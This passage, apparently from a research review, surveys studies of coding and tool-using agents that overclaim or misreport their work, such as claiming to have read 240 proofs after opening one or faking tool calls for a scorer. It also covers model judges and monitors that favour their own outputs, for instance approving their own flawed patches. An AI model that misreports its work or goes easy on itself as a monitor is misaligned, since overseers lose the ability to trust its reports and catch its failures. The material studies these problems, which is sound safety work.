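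Twelve models attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code tasks, which left 1,140 runs. The researchers measured coverage without a model judge:

1. For each file, they listed the lines that appear in no other file in the task.
2. They saved every tool result that the agent received, including results that went to *subagents* (helper agents that it launched).
3. They counted a file as touched if at least one of its unique lines appeared in a tool result. A filename or an attempt to open the file did not count.

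Counting a file as read if the agent saw at least one line of it is a lenient standard. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol saw part of each of the 240 proofs but only 57% of their lines, and wrote that it had read all 240. That run counts as complete. Even by this standard, agents left at least one file unread in 774 runs (67.9%). Claude Opus 4.8 then sorted the reports from those 774 runs into three groups.

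| What the report did | Runs | Share of incomplete runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed a complete review | 409 | 52.8% |
| Left the gap unmentioned | 213 | 27.5% |
| Admitted the gap | 152 | 19.6% |

Smyth and colleagues call the first two groups misleading. Together they account for 622 runs, or 80.4% of the incomplete ones. Only the first group consists of overclaims. In the most extreme example they print, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote that it had read all 240 proofs in full, after opening one. A report can also leave out unfinished work while making only true statements. GPT-5.6 Terra correctly wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but it had not opened 85 of them. In another run, Claude Opus 5 honestly reported that it had read 74 proofs line by line and named 113 unread ones as the main gap.

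The judge had an easier job than most of the judges described earlier because it received the list of touched and untouched files and only had to decide what the agent's text claimed. When the researchers ran it eight times on each report, it gave the same verdict every time for 91% of reports, and most of the disagreements were between an overclaim and an omission. However, the researchers report no comparison with human labels. Such a comparison would help show whether the judge favors its own model family, since Claude Opus 5, which belongs to that family, had the lowest rate of misleading reports (59% of its incomplete runs, against 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna). The results could also be biased against Claude Opus, because the researchers refined the tasks by testing them mainly on it.

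Agents that skipped files missed more defects. The researchers had planted one to four defects in each task, such as an API that returned full payment-card numbers. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that touched every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 77%, partly because many of the admissions came from the proof task, where the defects were hard to spot. Agents that reported honestly therefore hadn't done better work, but users could tell from their reports that somebody still had to check the skipped files.

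The 67.9% and 80.4% figures apply to demanding reviews. Smaller sets of files did not reliably produce overclaiming, so the researchers made the tasks larger and spread the evidence across connected files. Agents probably overclaim less on short tasks.

### Reports from real coding sessions

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary work instead, using SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions from developers who agreed to log their conversations with coding agents. They drew two samples, one to classify false or unsupported claims and one to estimate how common such claims are.

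The classification uses cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted the problem. Two researchers independently sorted 339 such claims into eleven types, with an average agreement (kappa) of 0.757. The types form four categories, and a claim can belong to more than one.

| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent reported "Done" after 225 tests passed, but it had pushed the code to a branch that the pull request did not use |
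| Misreported observation | 13.3% | The agent reported 14 pending to-do items when there were 10 |
| Faulty technical explanation | 12.4% | The agent blamed one audio component for silent playback without having isolated the cause |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent reported that a fix was live and healthy, but the health check was for the previous version |

Much of the work in these examples was real. The tests did pass and the old version was healthy, so a reader who saw only those results might have believed the agents' other claims. The shares cover only problems that a user noticed and the agent conceded, and false claims that nobody noticed may be of other kinds. Settling a challenged claim took a median of three more user turns and about six minutes of the agent's time.

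For the second sample, the researchers selected sessions at random and took one report from each. Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.2%) contained at least one unfaithful claim. One researcher labelled the reports and another verified the labels, which is a weaker check than having both label the reports independently. A claim counted as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it went beyond what they established. The second condition covers some claims that may have been true, so "unfaithful" is broader than "overclaim". Claims that the records could not settle did not count as unfaithful, but the reports containing them stayed in the total. Yang and colleagues do not present the 37.2% as an estimate for the whole collection.

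They also built a detector, FaithDetector, which runs on GPT-6 Astra. It reads a report and the trajectory before it, picks out the checkable claims, and compares each one with the records, using the four categories as a guide. The baseline was the same model, given the same material and asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims. On 2,356 claims, FaithDetector found 87% of the unfaithful ones and the baseline found 60%. Of the claims FaithDetector flagged, 91% were unfaithful, compared with 79% for the baseline.

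The test does not show how much of the benefit came from the categories and how much came from checking claims one by one. The same team wrote the categories, the labels and the detector, so all three may share errors. Some false alarms occurred because FaithDetector was too strict. In one case, an agent said that an installation command had created a file. The file had not existed before, and the command had succeeded, but FaithDetector flagged the claim because the agent had not looked for the file afterwards.

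A different model judge did much worse on claims from the same collection. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) split agents' final reports into claims and used simple rules to match as many as they could to the log. They had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, judge the rest, then coded 99 of the claims it had judged by hand without seeing its verdicts.

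| | Haiku: supported | Haiku: unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| By hand: supported | 29 | 7 |
| By hand: unsupported | 37 | 26 |

Haiku accepted 67% of the claims, compared with 36% accepted by hand, and agreement between the two was low (kappa 0.185). Haiku accepted 37 of the 63 unsupported claims, for a specificity of 0.41. One claim that failed the hand check was "All tests pass", from a session in which the agent had searched the test files but never run them. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore draw no conclusion from Haiku's overall finding that 35% of claims were unsupported, and treat it as a minimum. The contrast with FaithDetector is due partly to the model and partly to the claims, since the rules had already removed the easy ones.

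The other measurements do not depend on Haiku's verdicts. The typical session had 59 actions and a report with four claims, and on average a report mentioned about one action in eleven. No summary could list everything, so leaving out an action is usually harmless. More worryingly, the further an agent strayed from its original plan, the more its report resembled that plan instead of the log.

### Claims of success in failed episodes

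In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, the study of model judges that Im cites, Advani (2026) measured how often agents claim success after failing a programmatic check. In 9,876 tau2-bench episodes from eight model families, the agents failed 1,730 times. Advani used patterns such as "has been processed" or "I cannot" in the closing message to sort the failures into 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 unclear cases. Hand labels matched the pattern-based labels on 91.5% of a sample of 200.

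False successes made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 48% in the shop tasks, but only 3% in the telecom tasks. In telecom, the simulated customer can also check and change the state of the system, which may discourage or expose a false claim. But telecom is the only domain with this feature, and it had only 15 false successes, so other differences between the tasks could explain the gap.

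In the second benchmark, AppWorld, coding agents operate simulated apps for email, payments and music. When an agent finishes, it writes "success" or "fail" to a database. Two of the four agent designs wrote "success" every time they finished, so their reports gave no information about which runs had succeeded. Advani excluded these designs, along with runs that ended without a status. The other two designs wrote "success" in 1,425 of 1,879 failed runs, or 75.8%. They ran on old models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, and current agents may behave differently.

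Advani then tested whether a monitor could tell false successes from real ones in tau2-bench. Five model judges with various prompts reached an AUROC of at most 0.64. A simple classifier that uses only the frequencies of words and word pairs reached 0.85 on tasks it had not seen in training. A variant scored 0.83. If people could review only a tenth of the episodes, this variant would direct them to 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge, though half of its flags would be false alarms.

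The judges seem to have trusted confident language. Their best result came from a prompt that left out the agent's closing message. They also rated runs where the agent admitted failure as more likely to have failed than runs where it falsely claimed success. This is partly reasonable, since "I was unable to cancel the booking" is good evidence that the agent did not cancel it.

The classifier learns how particular agents talk in particular settings. Its AUROC fell to about 0.70 when it moved between the airline and the shop, and rewriting honest closing messages in a confident style changed about a fifth to a quarter of the verdicts from both judges and classifiers. The classifier is useful for choosing which episodes to check, but it cannot confirm that a refund took place. All five judges were older models, and Im's results with GPT-5.6 Sol suggest that newer ones do better.

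On AppWorld, Advani reports 0.54 for the best judge and 0.95 for a classifier, but this comparison is misleading because the two had different tasks. The judges had to say whether each agent had completed its task, while the classifier had learned to identify whether a failed agent had claimed success. Every run in the judges' test had failed, so a perfect judge would have given the same answer every time and scored 0.5.

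### Where agents' claims held up better

Agents do not always overclaim. In *CodeActionBench*, Lyu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had agents control a simulated two-armed robot on 25 tasks, such as stacking blocks or hanging a mug. An agent can end an attempt by stating whether it succeeded, and a hidden program checks the physical result. Three of the nine combinations of model and harness usually ended with such a statement.

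| | GPT-6 Astra, Codex | Claude Opus 5, benchmark's harness | Claude Opus 5, Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 55 | 37 | 34 |
| Correctly claimed as successes | 54 | 36 | 30 |
| Failed attempts | 20 | 38 | 41 |
| Correctly reported as failures | 14 | 14 | 12 |
| Claimed as successes | 3 (15%) | 13 (34%) | 11 (27%) |
| No claim | 3 | 11 | 18 |

Nearly all the successes came with a correct claim, and overclaims made up 15% to 34% of the failures. Astra had the lowest rate, which is encouraging because it was also the best at the tasks. The two figures for Opus are misleadingly low, because many of its failed attempts ran out of time or tool calls before it could make a claim. When Opus did make a claim about a failed attempt, it overclaimed 48% of the time with either harness, compared with 18% for Astra. The other six combinations ended most attempts without a claim.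 Claude Sonnet 5 overclaimed only once in 75 attempts, but it made no claim in 70 of them.

When these agents reported a failure, they were almost always right. Across the three combinations, 40 of 42 reports of failure were correct, compared with 120 of 147 claims of success.

*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) found the same asymmetry in longer reports. The researchers asked coding agents to build or improve other agents, then compared 61 final reports with the coding agents' actions, the feedback they received and the finished code. The records contradicted 9 of the 40 reports that claimed completion and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. With so few admissions, the true rate of contradiction among them could still exceed 10%. Language models proposed the labels, and the researchers reviewed them.

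In most of the reports on newly built agents that the record contradicted, the builder vouched for code it had never run in its final form. In another, Qwen3.6 said its web-research agent was validated and all citations resolved, one round after feedback that no citations matched.

Far more of the work failed than these nine reports suggest. The newly built agents averaged only 11 out of 100 on cases the builders had not seen. Wang and colleagues did not count that failure against a report, because a builder can truthfully say that its agent passed the visible tests even if the agent fails on everything else. A team with time to check only some episodes should therefore start with the claims of success, and should check the result even when the report is accurate.

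### Why the rates cannot be compared

These studies count different things, as the table shows.

| Study | What counts | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | False claim of a complete review | 774 incomplete reviews | 52.8% |
| Smyth and colleagues | The same | All 1,140 reviews | 35.9% |
| Yang and colleagues | At least one false or unsupported claim | 435 reports, whatever the outcome | 37.2% |
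| Advani, tau2-bench | Closing message that claims success | 1,730 failed episodes | 35.6% |
| Advani, tau2-bench | The same | All 9,876 episodes | 6.2% |
| Wang and colleagues | Report that the records contradict | 61 final reports | 14.8% |

Three of the rates are close to 36% by coincidence. One is a share of all reviews, one is a share of reports with any unfaithful claim, and one is a share of failures. An agent that fails less often can mislead users in a higher share of its failures and still mislead fewer users overall.

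This happened in a second experiment by Smyth and colleagues, who ran six models 600 times with subagents forbidden and 600 times with subagents required. Requiring subagents reduced the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195, and the number of those with a misleading report from 276 to 183. Because incomplete reviews fell by a larger proportion, the share with a misleading report rose from 81% to 94%, which on its own would look like a decline in honesty.

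Error rates also depend on the unit being counted, because a longer report has more chances to contain an error. In the coding sessions, 37% of reports had at least one unfaithful claim, but the detector's published accuracy figures imply that only about a fifth of individual claims were unfaithful. Wang and colleagues also tested agents that the builders had modified, and 13 of 33 (39%) overclaimed at least once across six cases, so the rate per case could be much lower.

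The studies also differ in what the agent could have known. In OverclaimBench, the evidence against a claim was in the agent's own tool results. The robot-controlling agents had to judge from camera images and sensor readings, and never saw the hidden program's verdict. An agent that mistook a badly placed mug for a well-placed one made a more excusable false claim.

### False reports and intent

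These rates don't measure intent to deceive, because an agent can make a false report by mistake. In one of the coding sessions, an agent added calls to set up a database and reported that the tables would now exist. The setup routine discarded every instruction because each one began with a comment, and the agent discovered this only after the user complained. An agent can also misread a tool's output or repeat a subagent's mistake.

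The agent's claim to have read 240 proofs after opening only one is harder to explain as a slip. But the transcript shows only that the claim was false and that the agent had the evidence to know it. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward apparent success, but they did not test this.

METR's investigation of the security incident at OpenAI found stronger evidence of intent. According to Smyth and colleagues, agents that expected a scorer to read their transcripts tried out ways to tamper with them, and at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear signs of faked tool calls.

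## Whether models favour their own outputs

A team can make self-grading more formal than a closing report by giving the finished output to the same model in a fresh prompt and asking for a verdict, often without saying who produced it. The worry is *self-preference*, a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs, or those of its model family, more than their quality warrants. Most research on it concerns written answers, and only a few recent studies concern agents.

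### Early evidence from news summaries

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise articles from two news collections. They then showed each model its own summary next to one by another model or a person. In separate prompts, they asked which summary was better and which one the model had written. They asked each question with the summaries in both orders and averaged the results, because GPT-4 reversed its preference 25% of the time when the order changed, and Llama 2 did so 89% of the time.

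The models tended to prefer their own summaries, and GPT-4 could pick out its own with 73.5% accuracy. Training GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries raised their accuracy above 90%. The better a model became at recognising its summaries, the more strongly it preferred them. In another experiment, the prompt labelled each summary's source, but with the labels swapped. On one of the two collections, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to preferring the summary labelled as their own. The swap had no clear effect on the other collection, or on Llama 2.

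Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that these experiments could not separate favouritism from quality, but they offer one indirect argument for favouritism. If GPT-4 prefers its own summaries to GPT-3.5's with a probability of 0.7, and both models judge quality correctly, GPT-3.5 should prefer its own with a probability of 0.3. The two figures for each pair of models added up to more than 1, so at least one model in each pair overrated itself. The sum doesn't show which one, or why. Two models with different ideas of a good summary would each write to their own standard and then grade by it, even without recognising their own summaries.

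*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) suggests another explanation, which doesn't require a judge to recognise its own writing. Judges gave higher ratings to text with low *perplexity*, meaning text they could easily predict, and a model can usually predict its own writing easily.

### Allowing for quality

A judge that prefers its own answer may be right. If a model's answer is better than a rival's on 80 of 100 questions, a perfect judge would choose it 80 times. Measuring self-preference therefore requires an estimate of how often the model's answer was better.

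Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, took that estimate from a panel of three other models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. They call the panel's combined verdict the gold judgement, and their measure is

$$\text{DBG} = w_{\text{judge}} - w_{\text{gold}}$$

Here $w_{\text{judge}}$ is the share of comparisons in which the judge prefers its own response, and $w_{\text{gold}}$ is the share in which the panel prefers that response. In one test, Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own responses to Llama-3.1-70B's 52.3% of the time, while the panel preferred Qwen's 54.5% of the time. The DBG score was therefore −2.2 points, which does not indicate favouritism even though Qwen preferred its own responses more than half the time.

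On this measure, larger models were less biased. When versions of Qwen2.5 judged their own responses against Llama-3.1-70B's, the version with 0.5 billion parameters scored 41.7 points and the one with 14 billion scored 2.1. But a judge too weak to tell good responses from bad would be more or less guessing, so it would prefer its own about half the time, however poor they were. If its responses deserved to win 8% of the time, guessing alone would produce a score of 42.

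The gold judgement is also only a stand-in for quality. The panel agreed with people 74% of the time on 100 comparisons that both judged. Style accounts for part of the bias. When another model rewrote both responses in the same style, the bias score for Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, avoided the need for a panel by using mathematics, multiple-choice and programming questions, which a program can mark. Eleven judges each compared their own answers with those of the same seven models. Two of the measures use only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong:

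$$\text{LSPR} = \frac{\text{judge chose its own answer, and it was right}}{\text{judge chose its own answer}}$$

$$\text{HSPP} = \frac{\text{judge chose its own answer, and it was wrong}}{\text{judge's own answer was wrong}}$$

LSPR stands for legitimate self-preference ratio, and HSPP for harmful self-preference propensity. A judge can score high on both. Suppose a judge's own answer is right on 190 of 200 such questions and wrong on 10. It chooses its own answer on 180 of the 190 and 8 of the 10, or 188 times in total. Its LSPR is 180/188, or 96%, and its HSPP is 8/10, or 80%.

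The strongest models had this profile. On the mathematics questions, Qwen2.5-72B had an LSPR of 97% and an HSPP of 86%. Better problem-solvers were more accurate judges overall, but when their own answer was wrong, they were more likely to prefer it to the correct one. This pattern was weaker for programming. One study found that larger models are less biased, while this one found that they are more biased on the questions they get wrong.

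Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, compared only responses of about equal quality. Twenty models answered 100 questions, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored each answer from 0 to 10. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points. The measure is

$$\beta = \text{PIR} - \text{PIR}_{\text{null}}$$

PIR, the probabilistic inclination ratio, is the share of equal pairs in which the judge chose its own answer in both orders. The null version measures how often the judge, given pairs of other models' answers, chose the one designated in advance in both orders. A positive β means the judge favours its own answers.

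Eight models significantly favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no clear bias. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74.1% of equal pairs against a baseline of 43.4%, for a β of 0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19.3% against a baseline of 42.2%, for a β of −0.229. The ability to tell a much better answer from a worse one did not predict neutrality. Of the 13 models that could do this reliably, six favoured their own answers by more than 0.08, four favoured others' by more than 0.08, and three fell in between.

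Some of the pairs were probably not equal, because the two scoring models differed by 0.54 points on average on the same answer. The baseline also does not correct for a judge's general preferences. A judge that always picks the longer answer, and always writes the longest one, would have a PIR of 1 and a baseline of 0.5 even if it could not tell which answer was its own.

### Another model's wrong answer as a control

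The most serious objection concerns what a judge does when it is out of its depth. An HSPP of 86% looks damning, but a model that could not solve a problem is poorly placed to recognise the correct solution, and it might have preferred a wrong answer from any source. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by keeping the question and the better answer but replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer. Their measure is the average difference

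$$T = \text{mean of } \bigl[s(\text{own wrong answer}) - s(\text{other model's wrong answer})\bigr]$$

where $s$ is the probability that the judge votes for the wrong answer over the correct one. In this constructed example, the judge got four questions wrong:

| Question | Vote for its own wrong answer | Vote for another model's wrong answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
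| 2 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

Without the control, the judge seems to favour its own errors 55% of the time. With the control, only 5 of those percentage points, about 9% of the original figure, depend on whether the error is the judge's own.

Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier studies with this control, including those by Panickssery and both Chen teams. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured bias remained on average, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. On the news summaries, the bias reversed. GPT-4 voted for its own inferior summaries about 48% of the time, but it was 18 to 23 percentage points more likely to vote for another model's inferior summaries. The judges' votes were also about as uncertain when the wrong answer was their own as when it was another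 model's, which is consistent with hard questions causing most of the apparent bias.

The average covers very different results, and the bias that survives is concentrated in larger models. These are the figures for Qwen2.5 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam:

| Parameters | Vote for its own wrong answer | Excess over another model's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 53.9% | 2.8 points |
| 7 billion | 52.8% | 10.3 points |
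| 14 billion | 60.0% | 12.9 points |
| 32 billion | 67.6% | 17.1 points |
| 72 billion | 62.0% | 19.3 points |

The Llama models show a similar rise, up to 23.3 points for Llama-3.3-70B. This helps explain the conflict over size. On the general instructions that Chen, Wang and colleagues used, the smallest Qwen voted for its own inferior answers 49.8% of the time, 0.2 points less often than for another model's, as would be expected from guessing. Large models guess less, so more of their remaining preference for their own errors needs another explanation.

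Even that remainder may have a cause other than favouritism. Judges tend to accept mistakes they would make themselves, but may detect a different mistake in another model's wrong answer. Roytburg and colleagues partly tested this by using only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. The results were consistent with the main ones but less precise. The control could also remove some real favouritism, because a substitute from a related model might benefit from the same bias.

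When a judge passes a wrong answer, the remedy depends on the cause. If the judge favours its own work, an equally able judge from another model family should do better. If the judge cannot solve the problem, the team needs a more capable judge or better evidence, such as a test result.

The same distinction applies to asking the judge to reason before it votes. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that this substantially reduced harmful self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues used the matched control and found inconsistent effects, with Qwen models sometimes becoming more biased. Reasoning may therefore help mainly by making the judge better at solving the problem.

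### Style and labels

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) removed writing style from the comparison by having ten models choose sets of story constraints from a shared pool and then judge such sets. Each model's choices still followed a recognisable pattern. When the judges did not know which model had made a selection, self-preference disappeared, and they slightly disfavoured their own selections even after the researchers controlled for quality and strictness.

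A bias returned when authorship labels were added. Judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own and lower scores to those labelled as another's, whether or not the label was true. Removing the labels is therefore a simple precaution, but it may not be enough when the text keeps its style. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked one another's answers to medical questions. On average, the judges ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the other seven did, and knowing which model had written an answer did not explain the gap. Part of the gap arises because a judge that moves its own answer up the list also moves others down. If all eight judges were equally biased, this effect would account for about an eighth of the gap.

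### Whether rubrics remove the bias

Marking each criterion of a rubric separately should leave less room for favouritism than one overall judgement does. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this with twelve models, each acting as both author and judge. They began with criteria that a program can check, such as whether a response contains no commas or whether a piece of code passes a given test. For each judge, they calculated

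$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{share of its own failed items that it marks as passed}}{\text{average share for unrelated models' failed items}}$$

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On IFEval, a set of simple instructions, eleven of the twelve ratios were above 1, but most were close to 1 and only two clearly differed from it. On LiveCodeBench, where the judge had to decide whether a program would pass each test, the ratios were 1.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 5.97 for GPT-oss-120B and 20.15 for GPT-5.

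GPT-5 judged more accurately than you might expect from its ratio, with 97% of its verdicts on this benchmark correct. A judge can have a ratio of 20 by wrongly passing just 0.5% of other models' failed tests and 10% of its own. To check whether GPT-5's failures were simply harder to judge, Pombal and colleagues grouped the programs by how often all twelve judges got them right. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in the three harder groups and was zero in the easiest.

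This is a weaker control than a matched wrong answer. The groups reflect how hard a program is for judges in general, but GPT-5 may have particular trouble judging the programs it got wrong. If it misread a problem when writing the code, it could misread it again when judging. A stricter control would compare GPT-5's verdicts on its own failed program and on another model's program that failed the same test.

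Judges showed much less self-preference when using rubrics than when choosing between two responses, but rubrics were not clearly better than asking for a single score. A majority vote of five judges from different families reduced the bias further but did not eliminate it.

Pombal and colleagues also used HealthBench, which grades medical conversations against 48,562 criteria written by people. Many of these are matters of judgement, so the reference was a majority vote of five models. After allowing for each judge's general strictness, GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 points too many out of 100 and Gemma 3 4B gave itself 10.9. The Llama models showed no strong self-preference. The criteria most vulnerable to it were of these kinds:

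- negative criteria, which take points away from a response that meets them
- criteria about communication
- criteria about global health and about when to refer a patient to emergency care.

Criteria about following instructions were less vulnerable to the bias. On IFEval, removing the criteria on which judges often disagreed also reduced it, so a team can use disagreement to help find criteria to rewrite.

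The evidence for family preference on HealthBench is mixed. Gemma 3 4B overrated the two larger models in its family by 5.8 and 8.5 points. Those two models overrated Gemma 3 4B by 3 to 4 points, but Llama 4 Scout and Qwen 3 30B, which are from other families, overrated it by about as much, so family preference may not be the reason.

### From written answers to agents

Judges' preference for their own model family is clearer in agents' conversations. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) used four judges to score agents that handled customers' complaints. After the researchers put the scores on a common scale, every judge gave its largest advantage to agents from its own family, though GPT-5 gave its family a smaller advantage than the other judges gave theirs. *GAUGE* (2026) compared two judges of agents that carry out tasks for simulated users. On a seven-point scale, Claude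 Opus 4.8 scored agents higher than GPT-5.5 did, and the gap was 0.75 points wider for Claude agents than for others. The comparison does not show whether Claude Opus 4.8 marked the Claude agents up or GPT-5.5 marked them down. The two judges still ranked the agents in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.92, so the 0.75-point difference matters more when a team compares scores with a fixed pass mark than when it ranks agents.

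*AgentJudgeBench* (2026) comes closest to testing judgements of actions, because it compares judges' scores for agents' tool calls with scores computed by a program. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.4 overrated its own calls by 0.012 on average, and its errors on four other models' calls ranged from −0.024 to +0.034, so it showed no self-preference overall. But when scoring the accuracy of the sequence of calls, it overrated itself by 0.172 and no other model by more than 0.008. An average over several criteria can hide such a bias. Sequence accuracy could matter more than the average if the order of calls decides whether an agent verified a customer before paying a refund.

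These results give little reason to expect a large, uniform self-preference in verdicts on agent outcomes, but they don't justify assuming that a judge is neutral. Self-preference varies in size and even direction between judges, and much of what early studies measured was difficulty with hard questions. Answering a question such as "Did the refund reach the original card?" depends less on taste than rating the quality of a summary, but the coding results suggest that an objective question doesn't ensure neutrality when the judge has to work out the answer by reading.

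To adapt the matched control to its own episodes, a team can take tasks that both its agent and an agent from another family failed, according to the reference dispositions, and compare how often the judge passes each agent. The two agents will usually have failed in different ways, so some of the difference in pass rates may come from the failures themselves. Experiments on self-attribution bias avoid that problem by keeping the action the same and changing only whether it appears as the judge's own earlier turn.

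## What changes when a model judges its own action

*Self-attribution bias* is a model's tendency to rate the same action more favourably when it appears as the model's own earlier turn. A model can also overrate its work for reasons unrelated to authorship. In this constructed example, a judge estimates the probability of success for each of four refund episodes, of which the first two succeeded.

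| | Success | Success | Failure | Failure | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good judge | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1 |
| Generous scale | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Poor discrimination | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| Good judge, rating the episodes as its own | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.40 | 0.75 |

The generous judge's scores predict 3.6 successes instead of two, but they still rank both successes above both failures, so a formula could correct them. The judge with poor discrimination gets the total right, but its scores don't separate the failed refunds from the successful ones. In the last row, the good judge is scoring its own actions, which raises its scores, mostly for the failures, and puts one failure above a success.

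### The same patch in three places

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to rate actions such as code patches on a ten-point scale. They changed where the action appeared in the conversation:

- **New context (the baseline):** the patch is part of the user's message, as a proposal to assess.
- **Previous turn:** the patch appears as the model's own earlier reply, and the user then asks for a rating.
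- **Same turn:** the model writes the patch and rates it in a single reply.

For each action $i$, the effect of authorship is the difference between two ratings:

$$\Delta(i) = r_{\text{self}}(i) - r_{\text{base}}(i)$$

The correctness test used SWE-bench problems that a weaker model had failed to solve, with the benchmark's own tests as the reference. In a new context, the ratings separated passing patches from failing ones with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the patch was in the previous turn and to 0.89 when it was in the same turn. A failing patch therefore outranked a passing one in about 1% of pairs in the new context and in 8% to 11% under self-attribution. Ratings of failing patches rose more than ratings of passing ones, so subtracting a constant from the ratings would not correct them.

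The size of this drop is uncertain because the paper describes the 0.99 in two ways. One passage gives it as the baseline for a model rating its own patches. Another passage and the researchers' LessWrong post, *Self attribution bias when AI monitors go easy on themselves*, give it as the result for patches the rater had not written. The accompanying figure compares GPT-5's ratings of its own code with Claude Sonnet 4's ratings of GPT-5's code. If the 0.99 came from Claude, part of the drop could be due to differences in how the two models rate code.

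Khullar and colleagues avoided this problem in a second comparison. They had models rate both their own and other models' patches, then compared each model's ratings of patches attributed to it with its own baseline. The increase was largest when the rater had written the patch and often disappeared when another model had. The layout alone therefore cannot explain most of the effect on code.

In a new context, average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other whether the prompt attributed the patch to the rater, to another model or to nobody. Such labels also seem to have little effect on newer models. According to *Section 4b*, a summary of part of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, telling that model or Claude Opus 4.6 that Claude had written a transcript shifted ratings by less than 0.2 points out of 10. The older Haiku 4.5 showed measurable favouritism.

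Khullar and colleagues varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before rating the security risk of its code, and more reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias either.

In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve a patch with a security flaw when the patch was presented as its own. In a few cases, a model rated an action 9 or 10 for risk in a new context but 0 when the action appeared as its own. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times rarer. Most of the risk tests had no reference dispositions, so they don't measure how much accuracy the monitors lost.

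A self-grader may do well on an anchor set that contains only episodes from people or other models, then pass many more of its own failures in use. The anchor set should therefore include labelled episodes from the same model, in the layout that the team will use.

### How general the effect is

Khullar and colleagues used short interactions, so it is unclear how large the bias would be after hundreds of tool calls. The bias also varies between tasks. When the models rated ready-made essays for harmfulness, three of the ten in the paper's ranking were more lenient towards essays presented as their own, and seven were harsher.

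One rival explanation is that a longer conversation makes a model check less carefully, whoever wrote the patch. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found evidence of this. In its experiment, a model continued nearly finished chains of reasoning from which the last 64 tokens (short pieces of text) had been cut. With a long added input, the model ended its reasoning within the next 64 tokens 46% of the time, compared with 21% without it, and used fewer words such as "wait" and "but". This effect could contribute to the bias, and might help explain why Khullar and colleagues found some shifts in risk ratings even for actions that the rater had not produced. It doesn't explain why a model's own patches gained more than another model's in the same layout.

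An earlier benchmark, *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), found a related problem. Models left errors in their own output but corrected the same errors when they came from outside. Adding a word such as "But" or "However" after the error prompted some corrections, so the models could find the errors but often did not.

Studies of review and revision give weaker support. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documents and scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, then had the same model review them. Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines the share of planted errors found with the share of comments that matched a planted error.

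| Reviewer's context | F1 |
|---|---|
| Fresh session, finished work only | 28.6% |
| Same session, one review | 27.1% |
| Fresh session, with the original request | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | 21.7% |

Only the gap between the first and last rows has strong statistical support. Song's first version also reported a clear advantage over a single review in the same session. That advantage disappeared after Song averaged the repeated runs and excluded one run whose records could not be verified. Song planted the errors instead of using the model's own mistakes, which may have weakened any effect of authorship.

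Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, tested whether models defend their own mistakes. Four mid-tier models wrote drafts that broke a simple instruction, such as leaving out a required word. A program confirmed the error and checked that a small edit fixed it. The drafting model then accepted or rejected the edit in the original conversation, and a model from another family judged it in a new conversation. The drafting models rejected 15.3% of the valid edits, and the models from other families rejected 20.4%. The difference of −5.1 percentage points has a 95% interval from −12.9 to +2.7, so there was no sign that the drafting models defended their drafts.

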